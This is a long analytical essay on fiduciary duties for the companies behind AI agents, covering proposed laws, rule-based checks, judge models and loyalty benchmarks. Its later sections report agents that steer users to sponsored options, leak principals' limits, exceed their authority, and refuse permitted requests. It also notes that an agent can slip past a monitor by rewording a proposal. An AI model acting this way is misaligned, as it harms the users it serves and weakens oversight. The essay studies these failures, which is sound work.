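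None of this helps customers who use an AI agent to trade without an adviser. In 2026 Democratic members of a congressional committee asked the SEC about such trading on retail brokerage platforms and raised the accountability of AI developers, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*. Daly had already asked whether some AI systems would require registration as investment advisers, in a February speech that Charltons Quantum summarises. If so, the company offering the system would presumably have to register and would owe fiduciary duties under the existing statute.

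### A statutory duty for developers and deployers

In August 2026 researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI proposed a new statutory duty of loyalty. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, would apply it to developers and deployers when an AI agent under their control acts with a user's delegated authority. Following ERISA's functional definition, a company would be a fiduciary only within the scope of the task the user had delegated. The law would initially cover sectors that already have fiduciary duties, such as finance and healthcare. Companies would have at least four obligations:

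- They would disclose commercial relationships, such as referral fees or revenue sharing, that could influence the AI agent's decisions.
- They would ensure that the AI agent does not steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine users' interests. An example is booking an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper ones with better reviews.
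- They would use data from the AI agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to another use, such as advertising or training models.
- They would get the user's explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions, or in sensitive areas such as financial services.

The obligation on steering is weaker than the traditional no-conflict rule, because a company breaches it only by materially harming the user's interests. A trustee who earns a commission by insuring trust property must hand it over even if the insurance was the best available. Under the proposal, a company could apparently keep a disclosed commission on a hotel that suited the user. Genasci Smith and colleagues themselves doubt that disclosure is enough, since users often cannot see which options the AI agent rejected. A rule letting users recover any commission they had not knowingly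 agreed to would be easier to enforce, because they would only have to prove that the company received it.

Genasci Smith and colleagues rely on legislation because they think common law is unlikely to impose the duty. In their view, legal agency requires the principal to have direct control over the legal agent's actions. This argument is stronger for developers than for deployers. Users have no say in how a developer trains a model, and may not even know which model they are using. But a deployer that uses a customer's card to buy what the customer asks for is in a similar position to a broker, whose client does not direct every step but keeps control by giving instructions or withdrawing authority. Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that such a deployer's role is analogous to a legal agent's, but still think that imposing the duty would take a statute or regulation.

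They also think private lawsuits would not be enough, even if the statute allowed them, because users would rarely notice a breach and each would usually lose little. Suppose a company steers two million bookings a year to partner hotels that charge users $15 more per booking and pay the company a $10 commission. Each year, users would lose $30 million and the company would gain $20 million, but hardly anyone would sue over $15. Users could combine their claims, but *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the paper by Cheong and colleagues, points out that terms of service often rule out class actions and require arbitration.

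Genasci Smith and colleagues would require companies to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency. These reports would help with obvious errors, such as an unauthorised payment, but less with steering users towards options that benefit the company, which it may not recognise as an incident or may prefer not to investigate. A draft Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would prohibit AI agents from benefiting themselves at users' expense.

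### Duties that courts could find without a statute

Some scholars think judges can already decide who owes fiduciary duties when software acts, under existing law. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks argued in April 2026 that these duties can arise from how an AI system presents itself. A court would consider how the company markets and designs the system, what the system tells users about its role, and how users actually rely on it. The deployer would owe duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality, but only for what the system had in effect undertaken to do. For example, a medical chatbot's deployer would not take on all the duties of a doctor. The deployer could not use standard terms of service to avoid the duties it does owe.

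American precedent gives this argument some support. The investment adviser in *Burdett v. Miller* became a fiduciary partly because of how he presented himself, and a company could become one in much the same way through software. TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties* also stresses that courts have no fixed list of fiduciary relationships and recognise new ones by weighing several factors.

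English courts would probably be harder to persuade after *Hopcraft*, which requires an undertaking of loyalty. The car dealers' offers to find the best finance were not enough, so an AI agent's promise to find the best price may not be either. An airline's booking assistant resembles those dealers, since any customer can see that it is there to sell the airline's tickets. *Agents Aren't Agents* likewise treats the user of such an assistant as at most the airline's counterparty, not the assistant's principal. An app that has no tickets of its own and offers to search every airline for the user is closer to the independent broker that the UK Supreme Court distinguished from the dealers. Amazon's shopping assistant falls in between, because it recommends Amazon's products but can also buy from other shops.

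In philosophy, Lange's *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) reaches a similar view of where the duty comes from. Lange begins with long-term use, in which the developer has discretion over important interests that the user cannot protect alone, and the user comes to rely on the developer's judgement. Lange accepts that discretion alone does not create a fiduciary duty, since employers have discretion over employees without owing them one. The developer must also have undertaken to act for the user, and Lange thinks it does so by designing a system that appears attentive to the user's interests and invites reliance.

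Lange judges the strength of that undertaking by the system's purpose, how much personal information it invites users to share and how long the company designed the relationship to last. These factors suit an assistant that someone has used for months better than an AI agent that receives £50,000 to make a single purchase, because the agent's user may disclose little and never use it again. Traditional law would focus on the agent's power over the money, and it can impose fiduciary duties for a single transaction, such as an auctioneer's sale of one painting.

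Lange uses "developer" for whoever has the relevant control, so several companies can owe the duties. The company that sets a model's training objectives owes loyalty in choosing them, and the company that monitors and updates the system owes care and good faith in doing so. Companies that share control share the duties. Lange does not decide who owes the duties when people run a downloaded model on their own computers. In that case, there may be no company with continuing control, and the user is much more like the owner of an ordinary tool.

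### Duties for an AI manager with legal personality

A few scholars have considered whether software could itself be a fiduciary. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) describes a proposal for "artificial fiduciaries" that would sit on company boards as independent directors alongside humans, with duties adapted to software. Rhee (2026), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, argues that an AI system should not manage a business unless it can be subject to duties and held accountable, which would require legal personality. The owners could then contract with it for fiduciary duties, require their own approval for certain decisions, monitor it and keep the power to remove it. Owners would have more reason to monitor it if they might be liable to outsiders.

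Much of the protection in this scheme comes from the owners rather than from the AI manager's promise. If the manager has no assets, suing it for breach of contract would recover nothing. Removing it is more useful, because that prevents further harm even though software has no salary to lose. But the owners have to discover the problem first, and they are delegating partly because they lack the time or skill to make the decisions. The approach is even less suitable for a family trust, where the beneficiary may be a small child who cannot negotiate terms, monitor the manager or dismiss it.

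### Divided control and divided loyalty

Cheong and colleagues object that agency law assumes one principal and one legal agent, whereas several companies shape an AI agent's behaviour. One trains the model, another may run it on its servers, and a third adds instructions and tools before the user gives it a task. The user cannot see most of these influences. The companies may have different commercial interests, so Cheong and colleagues conclude that the software cannot give the user undivided loyalty. They think forcing it to could be dangerous, because it might ignore safety rules and help the user commit a crime.

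This objection is stronger against giving duties to the software than against giving them to a company. Human legal agents do not have to follow unlawful instructions, so a company would not be disloyal if its AI agent refused to help with fraud, but it would be if the agent secretly chose a worse product in return for a commission. The duty of loyalty covers the company's interests in the transaction and does not require it to let the user control everything.

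It can also be hard to prove who caused a loss. If an AI agent sells shares at the wrong time, the cause could be the model, the added instructions or a faulty data feed, and outsiders may not have access to the records. Cheong and colleagues also doubt that courts could simply apply the rule that employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit within the scope of their employment. Judges decide what falls within that scope by considering factors such as drunkenness and personal motives, which have no clear equivalent in software.

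A conflict of interest is easier to prove than carelessness. Someone who claims a fiduciary's unauthorised profit does not have to prove a loss, so the main questions are which company was a fiduciary and what it received. A commission usually appears in somebody's accounts, even if nobody can explain the model's decision. To prove carelessness, the user has to connect a particular mistake to the loss.

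Making one company responsible to the user would help. *Agents Aren't Agents* imagines LitAI, a literary agency whose AI agents pitch new authors' books to publishers. A legal agent can appoint a subagent to do part of its work, but LitAI's software cannot be one, because a subagent must be personally liable to the author and put the author's interests ahead of LitAI's. The paper concludes that LitAI would have to be the author's legal agent and take full responsibility for what its software does. The author would then have one company to sue, and LitAI could try to recover its losses from the model's developer under their contract. LitAI is better placed than the author to negotiate that contract and insist on access to records.

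Cheong and colleagues also suggest legislation that divides duties among several companies, as the Investment Advisers Act does among advisers, brokers and the firms that hold clients' assets. If a defendant controls the evidence, a court could require it to disprove the claim. Trust law already similarly requires trustees to prove their expenditure.

### The conflict with duties to shareholders

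The best-known objection to making technology companies fiduciaries predates AI agents. About a decade ago Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed treating companies that hold large amounts of personal data as "information fiduciaries" for their users. The law professors Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in 2019 that directors already owe duties to shareholders, who may profit from the practices that harm users. For example, a company that earns more by keeping people online longer cannot maximise its profits while putting users' interests first.

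Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that companies in finance and healthcare already owe duties to clients and patients, and that these sometimes override duties to shareholders. For example, the directors of a bank that acts as a trustee should try to make money for shareholders, but they cannot do so by having the bank buy a trust's land for itself. The duty to beneficiaries limits how the bank may earn its profits, much as other laws do. Khan and Pozen's argument therefore does not show that the duties are legally incompatible.

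Loyalty can be expensive. Suppose a shopping service has ten million users who each spend $1,000 a year through its AI agent, and sellers pay it an average commission of 2%. The service earns $200 million a year in commissions. To give them up without losing revenue, it would have to charge each user $20 a year, and some would leave. It could instead ask users for informed consent to the commissions, or accept the same percentage from every seller. A uniform percentage would remove the reason to favour one seller over another at the same price, but the service would still have a reason to favour more expensive products because it would earn more from them.

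The conflict is harder to manage if the company's interest affects how it trains the model. Under Lange's rule, a company must eliminate a conflict if it can, neutralise it if it can't eliminate it, and stop the activity if it can do neither. A financial adviser can separate advice from commission, for example by accepting only a flat fee. But a company that trains an assistant to keep users engaged may be unable to tell which answers serve the user and which only prolong the conversation. The rule might therefore require it to stop using engagement as a training target. For companies that depend on engagement, Khan and Pozen were right that loyalty would require a different business model.

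They also doubted that anyone could enforce such duties for very large numbers of users, and worried that calling companies fiduciaries would weaken support for stronger regulation. Lange responds by limiting the theory to extended use of AI assistants and presenting it as an addition to regulation and competition policy, not a substitute. Marks argues that Balkin's proposal failed because digital platforms had no defined task and users did not really delegate anything to them. An AI agent with a user's instructions and payment card has both a defined task and delegated authority. The concern about weaker regulation is harder to dismiss, and would be justified if users could sign away the new duty by accepting the terms of service.

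## Writing the duties as rules for an AI agent

Making a company responsible for its AI agent gives the company a reason to control the agent, but engineers need a more precise requirement than "be loyal" to build and test against. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, suggest reading agency law as a specification, a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet. They think this suits software better than the incentives and penalties that work on people. Some duties are much easier to turn into such a list than others.

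### Five checks on one investment

Suppose a college pays a deployer $100,000 a year for an AI agent that invests its $50 million endowment. The agent is about to put $4 million into a fund that tracks world share prices. Fund A charges 0.60% a year, or $24,000, and pays the deployer a yearly rebate of 0.25%, or $10,000. Fund B tracks the same index for 0.10%, or $4,000, and pays no rebate. Engineers could write one check for each duty:

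| Duty | Rule for the AI agent | Data the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Act only within permissions that the college can withdraw | Who may give instructions; allowed assets, amounts and payees; expiry dates |
| No conflicts | Do not deal with a listed affiliate without the college's approval | Ownership, contracts and payments that link the deployer or developer to sellers |
| No unauthorised profits | Pass every benefit from a trade to the college, apart from the agreed fee | The deployer's receipts, matched to trades |
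| Duty to account | Enter every action in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed | Instructions, options, prices, payments and approvals, with bank records to compare |
| Care | Complete set steps before trading | The investment policy, the whole portfolio and independent data on similar funds |

Permissions are the easiest to enforce, because a bank or broker can refuse an order whatever the model outputs. The college might allow purchases of listed funds up to $5 million each, and payments only to its own accounts. The bank or broker would then refuse a $40 million order with an extra zero, a transfer to a fraudster, and any trade made after the college had withdrawn permission. Desai and Riedl argue that such controls can restrict an AI agent more strongly than the law restricts a human one. In one of their examples, an AI agent tries to buy a rare book whose price rival pricing programs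 have pushed up to $24 million, and the user's card company declines the payment.

But a card limit reflects what the bank will lend, not what the user wants to spend. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, mention a real shopping agent that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, and no ordinary card limit would stop that purchase. Permissions also don't stop an agent from using its authority for an improper purpose. Buying Fund A is within the agent's authority, just as the trustee in *Grand View* stayed within the wording of its power. And unless the limit also applies to totals, the agent could make ten purchases of $4 million each.

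The list of affiliates resembles the Uniform Trust Code's list of a trustee's relatives and associates. Fund A's manager belongs on it because of the rebate, so the check blocks the purchase until the college's investment committee has seen the rebate and both funds' charges. The committee would presumably choose Fund B. Like the no-conflict rule, the check requires no judgement about the price or the agent's reasons for picking the fund.

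The rule misses any relationship that is not on the list. A fund manager could pay the deployer through a marketing firm, or give it cheap computing instead of cash. The deployer also has a reason to leave names off, so an auditor should compare the list with the deployer's contracts and receipts. The rule also misses conflicts between clients. If the college and another client both want the last places in a fund that is closing to new investors, there is no affiliate to flag. And if most sellers pay the deployer, the committee may get so many requests that it approves them without reading them.

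To enforce the no-profit rule, an accounting program would compare the deployer's receipts from the college's business with what the college agreed to:

amount owed to the college = total receipts − agreed fee

The deployer receives $110,000 if the agent buys Fund A, so it owes the college $10,000. If the fund's manager instead pays $1 million a year for "marketing support" after the deployer's clients have invested $400 million, the program needs a rule for dividing the payment. The college supplied 1% of the money, so it might receive 1% of the payment, again $10,000. Benefits without a price, such as advance information about the college's trades, may never appear in the accounts.

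Handing over the rebate does not make Fund A a good purchase. The college would still pay $14,000 a year after the rebate, compared with $4,000 for Fund B. The rule helps because it removes the deployer's reason to favour Fund A.

For the duty to account, the log can use a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data. Each entry's code depends on its own contents and on the previous entry's code:

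*h*ₙ = H(entryₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Changing one figure in an old entry changes that entry's code and every later code. Whoever controls the log could recalculate the whole chain, but if the college keeps its own copy of the latest code, the deployer cannot rewrite the log unnoticed.

A tamper-evident log does not reveal that an entry was false when it was written, or that an entry was never made. Here the log could accurately record the purchase of Fund A but omit the rebate, which went straight to the deployer. The college therefore also needs outside records, for the same reason that trustees do.

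Recording why the agent acted is harder still. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, notes that reliable records of an agent's reasons are not yet available. A model may generate an explanation that it chose Fund A for its long track record, but this could be plausible text unrelated to how it made the choice.

An auditor can test an AI agent's purpose in a way that would be impossible with a human trustee. If the deployer has kept the model version and all its inputs, the auditor can rerun the decision without the information about the rebate. Suppose the agent picks Fund A in 70 of 100 runs with that information and in 20 of 100 without it. That difference is much better evidence of purpose than the directors' testimony in *Eclairs*, and it answers Lord Sumption's question of whether the decision would have been the same without the improper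 purpose. The test fails if training has already biased the model toward Fund A's manager, because the bias remains when the auditor removes the rebate. Swapping the two funds' names might then reveal it.

Required steps suit the duty of care because courts judge a trustee's process rather than the result. Before buying, the agent might have to read the investment policy, check how much cash the college needs next year, and compare the fund with the three cheapest that track the same index. The comparison would show that Fund A costs $20,000 a year more than Fund B. But if the agent can choose the comparison funds, it can pick three that charge 0.80% and make Fund A look cheap, so someone else should supply the list. Even then, the check proves only that the agent completed the steps, not that it considered what it found, just as a file of reports does not prove that a trustee read them.

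### The AI AGENT Act

The AI AGENT Act is the fullest attempt to write such duties into legislation. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists him as the only sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Commerce Committee, where it was pending when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) described it later that month.

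The bill would let people use AI agents of their choice on online platforms with more than 50 million American customers. Companies that offer these "custodial user agents" would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission. The table compares the traditional rules with the duties in the June draft (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's account of the introduced bill includes the same main duties.

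| Draft duty | Nearest traditional rule | How the draft differs |
|---|---|---|
| No benefit to the agent "to the detriment of the user" | No-conflict and no-profit rules | Weaker, because the user must suffer a detriment |
| No reasonably foreseeable harm to the user | Duty of care | Stricter if read literally, because a prudent trustee may take risks |
| Consistency with the user's directions and reasonable expectations | A legal agent's authority | Similar |
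| No use of data beyond the delegated service | Confidentiality, and the no-profit rule for information | Stricter, because the user cannot consent to other uses |
| The care of an ordinarily prudent person in a similar position | Duty of care | Similar, but with no express mention of special skills |
| Real-time records, available on request | Duty to account | Faster, but the agent need not justify entries, and the user can have records deleted |
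| No transfer of authority to another company's system without specific permission | Rules on delegation | Stricter than modern American trust law |
| No waiver by contract or consent | Informed consent | Stricter |

The requirement of detriment is the largest departure from equity. If Fund A also charged 0.10% but paid the deployer a rebate of 0.05%, or $2,000, a fiduciary would have to hand over the $2,000 unless the college had given informed consent. Under the draft's test, the deployer could apparently keep it, even in secret, because the college would pay no more than for Fund B. The sponsor's summary, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, supports this reading by suggesting that agents could earn commissions from affiliate links if they do not put their own interests above the consumer's. The bill is aimed at consumers on large platforms, though, so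 it would probably not cover an endowment's investments. Its test is also hard to enforce, like the rule on steering that Genasci Smith and colleagues proposed, because users rarely know which better offers the agent passed over.

The draft is stricter than equity about consent, because its duties survive "any form of user consent". A traveller might willingly pay $3 more for a hotel in return for a free booking agent, and equity would allow that bargain if it were fair and fully disclosed. The draft appears to forbid it, although the company could charge the traveller a $3 fee instead. Distrusting consent is reasonable here, since few people read online terms. But the draft's rules combine oddly, because a company could keep a secret commission that cost the user nothing, yet not a fully disclosed one that cost the user a little. A better rule for both cases would require companies to hand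 over every commission that the user had not approved for that particular purchase.

The draft forbids a benefit to the "custodial user agent", which it defines as software, but commissions go to the company that provides the software. A court would probably read the clause to include the company, because otherwise it would have little effect, but a few more words would remove the doubt. The company must also take "reasonable measures" to ensure compliance, and the draft treats a pattern of violations as the company's own. That leaves the consequences of a single large violation unclear.

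The clauses on following directions and avoiding harm can also conflict. If a user tells an agent to put all her savings into one risky share, the agent must follow her directions and must also avoid foreseeable harm. The draft has no rule for which duty comes first. A human agent would normally warn her and then follow the instruction.

Enforcement is stronger than the duties might suggest. When setting a fine, the Commission would have to treat each affected user as a separate violation, so overcharging two million people by $15 each could bring a very large fine. The draft does not itself let users sue to recover a commission, but it overrides state law only where the two are inconsistent, so a state court could probably still apply the no-profit rule to a company it considered a fiduciary.

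The no-profit rule would help with a problem Goodman raises. Shoppers weigh price against quality, ethics and status, and an agent often has to guess the balance. An honest wrong guess may look the same as a choice that favours the agent's provider. Under the rule, the user recovers the commission in both cases, so nobody has to determine which one occurred.

### Training an agent to be loyal

Checks on transactions don't change how the model tends to behave. Riedl, a computer scientist, and Desai, a law professor, would also train models to value loyalty. Developers already train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, often by having people or another model rate a model's answers and then training it to make highly rated answers more likely.

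Riedl and Desai argue that these values are not enough. In their main example, a user asks for an item under $500. The agent finds it at $450 and $425 but buys it for $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user gets the item within budget and sees no harm, so the agent seems helpful. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Training for loyalty would mean rating the $425 purchase higher, with an exception for anything illegal. Riedl and Desai would also train agents to disclose whom they are acting for, so that a restaurant, for instance, could tell a regular customer's agent from a bot that resells reservations.

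In a variation, the agent is buying a phonograph and chooses the more expensive of two identical ones because the seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, a cause that fits the agent's training. Nobody receives a commission, so checking a list of affiliates or searching for profits would not reveal the problem, but comparing prices would. The agent has used the buyer's money for a purpose the buyer did not choose, which is legally closer to the problem in *Grand View* than to self-dealing.

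Training can cover situations that nobody listed, but the people who rate the agent's answers must know about the $425 offer and the deal with the other seller. If they see only a successful purchase under $500, they will reward the disloyal choice. After training, the deployer can also add instructions that conflict with what the agent learned.

The developer's rules determine how much weight a model gives to those instructions. Riedl and Desai examine the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. It ranks the platform's instructions first, then those of the business building a product on the model, then the user's. In one example, a company's assistant declines to discuss a competitor's product and offers to describe the company's own. That is reasonable for a seller's assistant, but it would be disloyal for an agent that a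 platform presents to shoppers as acting for them.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models ranks Anthropic, deployers and users in roughly the same order of trust. It lets deployers restrict what a model does for users but not turn the model against users' basic interests. This protects users from being deceived or manipulated in ways that harm them. It may not stop a deployer from limiting a shopping agent to sellers that pay commission, since that could count as an ordinary restriction. Neither company promises users undivided loyalty in its document.

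Both companies also restrict what a model may seek to gain. By late 2025, OpenAI's document barred its models from pursuing revenue for OpenAI, computing power, data or credentials as goals of their own. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not seek power in unauthorised ways. These rules depend on what the model is trying to do, which is hard to observe. The no-profit rule depends on what a fiduciary received, and it covers a commission paid to the deployer, which a ban on the model's own goals does not.

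### Working out what the principal's interests are

An agent can serve its principal's interests only if its designers have some account of what they are. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, propose a procedure of six steps for designing or auditing such a system. For the college, it would run as follows:

1. **Context.** The designers establish the setting and its rules, here the management of an endowment under the law on prudent investment.
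2. **Identification.** They decide who the principal is. It is the college, and not the member of staff who types the instructions.
3. **Assessment.** They work out the college's interests from data, or from a legal standard if there is one.
4. **Aggregation.** They decide how to balance competing interests, such as those of today's students and future ones, without favouritism.
5. **Loyalty.** They align the system with those interests and add specific rules, such as those on conflicts and disclosure.
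6. **Care.** They check that the design meets the standard of prudence for that setting.

Answering these questions in order prevents the common mistake of starting with whatever the system can easily measure. Assessment is the hardest step. Inverse reinforcement learning is one technique for inferring people's goals from their behaviour, but many different goals can explain the same behaviour. For example, a designer has to choose a discount factor *β*, the weight on a benefit that arrives one year later. A benefit of $1 million in thirty years is worth *β*³⁰ × $1 million today, or about $215,000 if *β* is 0.95 and $545,000 if it is 0.98. The designer cannot tell which value is right from the college's past spending, because high spending might mean that the college gives little weight to the future or that it thinks today's students have unusually urgent needs.

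People also act against their own interests, which is one reason to hire a fiduciary. Benthall and Shekman therefore prefer a system that serves the principal's best interests to one that simply obeys. Their example is an email provider that keeps deleted messages for a while in case the user deleted them by accident. They advise against letting a system keep learning its goals from users while it operates, because it could manipulate them.

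A legal standard can replace some of this guesswork. The prudent investor rule lets a designer aim for the best return at a suitable level of risk without measuring anyone's happiness. But such a standard can hide differences in what beneficiaries want, for instance if the college cares about which industries it invests in.

Benthall and Shekman call their procedure "necessary at best, and never sufficient" for complying with the law. A court could still find that a system designed this way had breached one of the general duties.

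### Why the rules stay incomplete

A designer who tried to replace those standards with rules would soon have too many cases to list. Twenty yes-or-no facts about an investment, such as whether the seller is an affiliate or the college needs the cash soon, can combine in more than a million ways. Many relevant facts are also matters of degree. Davis Wright Tremaine describes a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets one that costs far more than expected. A list of permitted hotels would not capture what the user meant by "good" on that trip.

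Leaving something out of an agent's objective can be worse than a small error in it, because an agent that pursues a goal hard will sacrifice whatever the goal omits. Benthall and Shekman cite a mathematical result that an incomplete objective can lead to arbitrarily harmful behaviour. Suppose the college's agent aims only for the highest return after fees, and funds that lock up money for ten years pay one percentage point more than the rest. The agent will put all $50 million into them, and the college will be unable to pay salaries. Adding a rule about cash solves that problem, but the objective may still omit other things the college needs.

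The standards also change as people learn more. Benthall and Shekman imagine a social media company that treats the time people spend on its service as a sign of their interests. That might once have been an honest assumption. After enough research on addiction, a court could call it careless, even if the company had not changed its code.

A second model could fill part of this gap by reviewing the proposal and the facts before each trade and judging whether a loyal and prudent fiduciary would go ahead. Developers already use models in a similar way during training, and Desai and Riedl consider them reasonably good at recognising whether an answer fits basic human values. The second model could identify discounted computing from a fund manager as a kind of rebate, even if the list of affiliates covered only cash.

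Loyalty is harder to assess than basic values because it often depends on facts outside the proposal. A judge that is not told about the rebate will approve the fund because it looks respectable. The deployer may also choose the judge and write its instructions, which recreates the original conflict of interest. If both models come from the same developer, they may miss the same problems.

Even an accurate judge would raise many false alarms when disloyal trades are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 proposed trades are disloyal, and the judge flags 90% of those and 5% of the others. It would flag 90 disloyal trades and 495 proper ones, so about 85% of its warnings would be false, and it would miss ten disloyal trades. A committee could review 585 trades instead of 10,000, but it might start to ignore the warnings.

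An agent may also get a disloyal proposal approved by rewording it and trying again. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of approval, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The system should therefore limit resubmissions and record every rejected version.

A judge should therefore supplement the fixed checks but have no power to override them. If Fund A is on the list of affiliates, buying it should require the college's approval, however persuasive the argument for the purchase. The judge is most useful for trades that pass every fixed check but still look wrong. It should work for the college or its bank and have access to the deployer's contracts and receipts.

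## Tests of loyalty and care in AI agents

Writing duties as rules does not guarantee that an AI agent will follow them, so researchers have begun to test agents' conduct. An early study, Nay's *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023), tested only whether language models could recognise a breach. Nay collected American court opinions from 2018 to 2022 that discussed fiduciary duties at length, and used a language model to divide just over 500 of them into steps. Each step recorded the situation, what someone did, and whether the court viewed that action favourably. Nay then hid the court's view and asked three OpenAI models to predict it.

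A model that always gave the same answer would have scored about 50%. The newest model, from late 2022, scored 78%, its predecessor 73%, and a smaller model from 2020 27%. The smaller model may have scored so low partly because models could also answer "unsure", which was never the right answer.

The 78% is hard to interpret because the model that achieved it also wrote the labels. Some labels look doubtful too. In the example Nay printed, about a bank's retirement plan, several actions labeled as negative in the court's view were ones the plaintiffs had only alleged.

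A model that recognises someone else's breach of duty may still commit one itself. Later researchers have therefore given models a principal to serve and recorded what the models do.

### Following a written contract

*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), a report for Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, tested OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini on 40 consumer and 7 business scenarios. The model was given a contract listing its duties and a file setting out its authority. For example, the file limited each purchase to $200 and named Apple and Amazon as approved sellers. Fixed rules checked specific conduct, and a larger model judged whether each whole response matched what a faithful agent should do.

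| What the test checked | Relevant scenarios | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response, consumer scenarios | 40 | 33 |
| Whole response, business scenarios | 7 | 7 |
| Loyalty: no influence from sellers' payments | 3 | 3 |
| Chance to confirm or correct a transaction | 47 | 47 |
| Obedience: respect for websites' machine-readable terms | 4 | 4 |
| Law before company policy | 3 | 3 |
| Proper dealing with another fiduciary | 1 | 1 |
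| Care | No separate score | – |

The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. A model that was disloyal one time in three would still pass all three conflict scenarios about 30% of the time (⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔). The confirmation check also passed replies to requests that involved no transaction. Greenwood corrected a similar fault in an earlier version of the software, which recorded a pass for loyalty in scenarios that contained no conflict.

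In all seven failures, the agent refused a request that was within its authority. When a user asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, the model replied that it could only carry out transactions with certain sellers. It refused to recommend a restaurant for much the same reason, although the file restricted only purchases. Such an agent avoids conflicts of interest but does not do the job it accepted. Greenwood suggests adding an explicit duty to act, with examples of tasks the agent should carry out.

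Greenwood presents the results as a baseline for the method and not as evidence that any product is loyal. The model stood in for a finished AI agent and had no memory or transaction records. The scenarios were written to test particular duties, so they do not represent what users typically ask. They also did not cover long conversations or outsiders' attempts to manipulate the agent.

### Negotiating for a principal

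Negotiation is a harder test because the other side gains if the agent fails its principal. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduces SovereignNegotiation-Bench, in which an AI agent negotiates over matters such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. The principal sets one price that the agent may accept without asking and a worse one that it must never go beyond. The agent must ask before accepting any offer between the two. The benchmark combines each of 252 situations with seven tactics by the other side, such as a false deadline or a request for private information, making 1,764 scenarios.

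The principal and the other side are both simple programs, so every agent faces the same opponent. Software can then find most breaches in the log without using a second model as a judge. The table shows the main events the software looks for and the range of results across 17 models.

| Duty | Event in the log | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | A deal worse than the principal's limit | 1–26% of negotiations |
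| Authority | A deal or a shared document that needed approval the agent had not obtained | 2–23% |
| Confidentiality | Telling the other side the principal's limit | 2–80% |
| Confidentiality | Revealing a sensitive fact, such as a passport number | 3–33% |
| Candour | Asking the principal to approve an amount that nobody had offered | 0–27% |
| Diligence | Escalating a dispute when an institution stonewalled | 7–75% of such cases |

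Liu counts a negotiation as a faithful success if the agent reaches the right outcome, which is sometimes to walk away, without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The models' rates of faithful success ranged from 6% to 75% across 1,435 scenarios. A simple rule-based program succeeded in 92%, although Liu wrote it knowing how the scenarios had been generated. Models that closed more deals also tended to have more faithful successes, but 48% of the 13,755 deals involved at least one breach.

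Revealing the principal's limit can be expensive. The fixed-rule program captured 70% of the gain available to the principal, but none after Liu added one sentence disclosing the limit. A seller whose minimum is $400 and who could get at most $500 would then receive $400 instead of $470. In one negotiation over a broadband bill, a model asked for a $165 credit but mentioned that its client would settle for $145 or more, and it got $145. The loss may be smaller in practice, because Liu designed the other side to exploit such a disclosure fully, which today's models often fail to do when they negotiate.

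The benchmark tests a narrower kind of loyalty than the law requires, because nobody pays the agent or its deployer to favour the other side. Most of these breaches resemble the solicitor's careless mistake in *Mothew* more than a trustee's self-dealing. The scores also don't cover the strongest AI agents, because Liu tested only models with publicly downloadable weights, with extended reasoning turned off or set low.

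#### Fewer leaks and more refusals

An agent can keep every secret by refusing to discuss anything. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) therefore counted both leaks and refusals of legitimate requests as harm to the principal. Li works for Pine AI, which sells an agent that handles bill disputes by phone.

Of 13 models, nine harmed the principal in at most 20% of trials, and three did so in 54% to 75%. Those three leaked information in 3% of trials but wrongly refused requests in 67%. The nine less harmful models leaked information in 12% of trials and wrongly refused requests in 14%. If the models had been scored only on leaks, the three that were least useful would have ranked as the most loyal.

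Li and Shi tried special instructions and further training, but each reduced one kind of failure and increased the other. When Liu gave the same instructions to one of the models in the negotiation benchmark, the model committed fewer breaches, but the share of negotiations ending in a deal fell from 59% to 26%, and its faithful success rate fell by seven percentage points.

Liu also tried a program that blocked deals the principal had not authorised. It stopped nearly all of these deals but could not prevent leaks of confidential information, because it did not read the agent's messages. Preventing leaks requires a separate check on what the agent writes.

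### When a sponsor pays the deployer

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 23 models handled a conflict of interest. Each model acted as an assistant on a flight-booking site that earned commissions from certain airlines. The site's instructions encouraged the model to favour those airlines but did not require it to. The model then had to recommend either a cheap flight or a similar sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

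Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. A client's wealth is no reason to recommend much the same flight at double the price, although a financial adviser may properly consider what a client can afford to lose.

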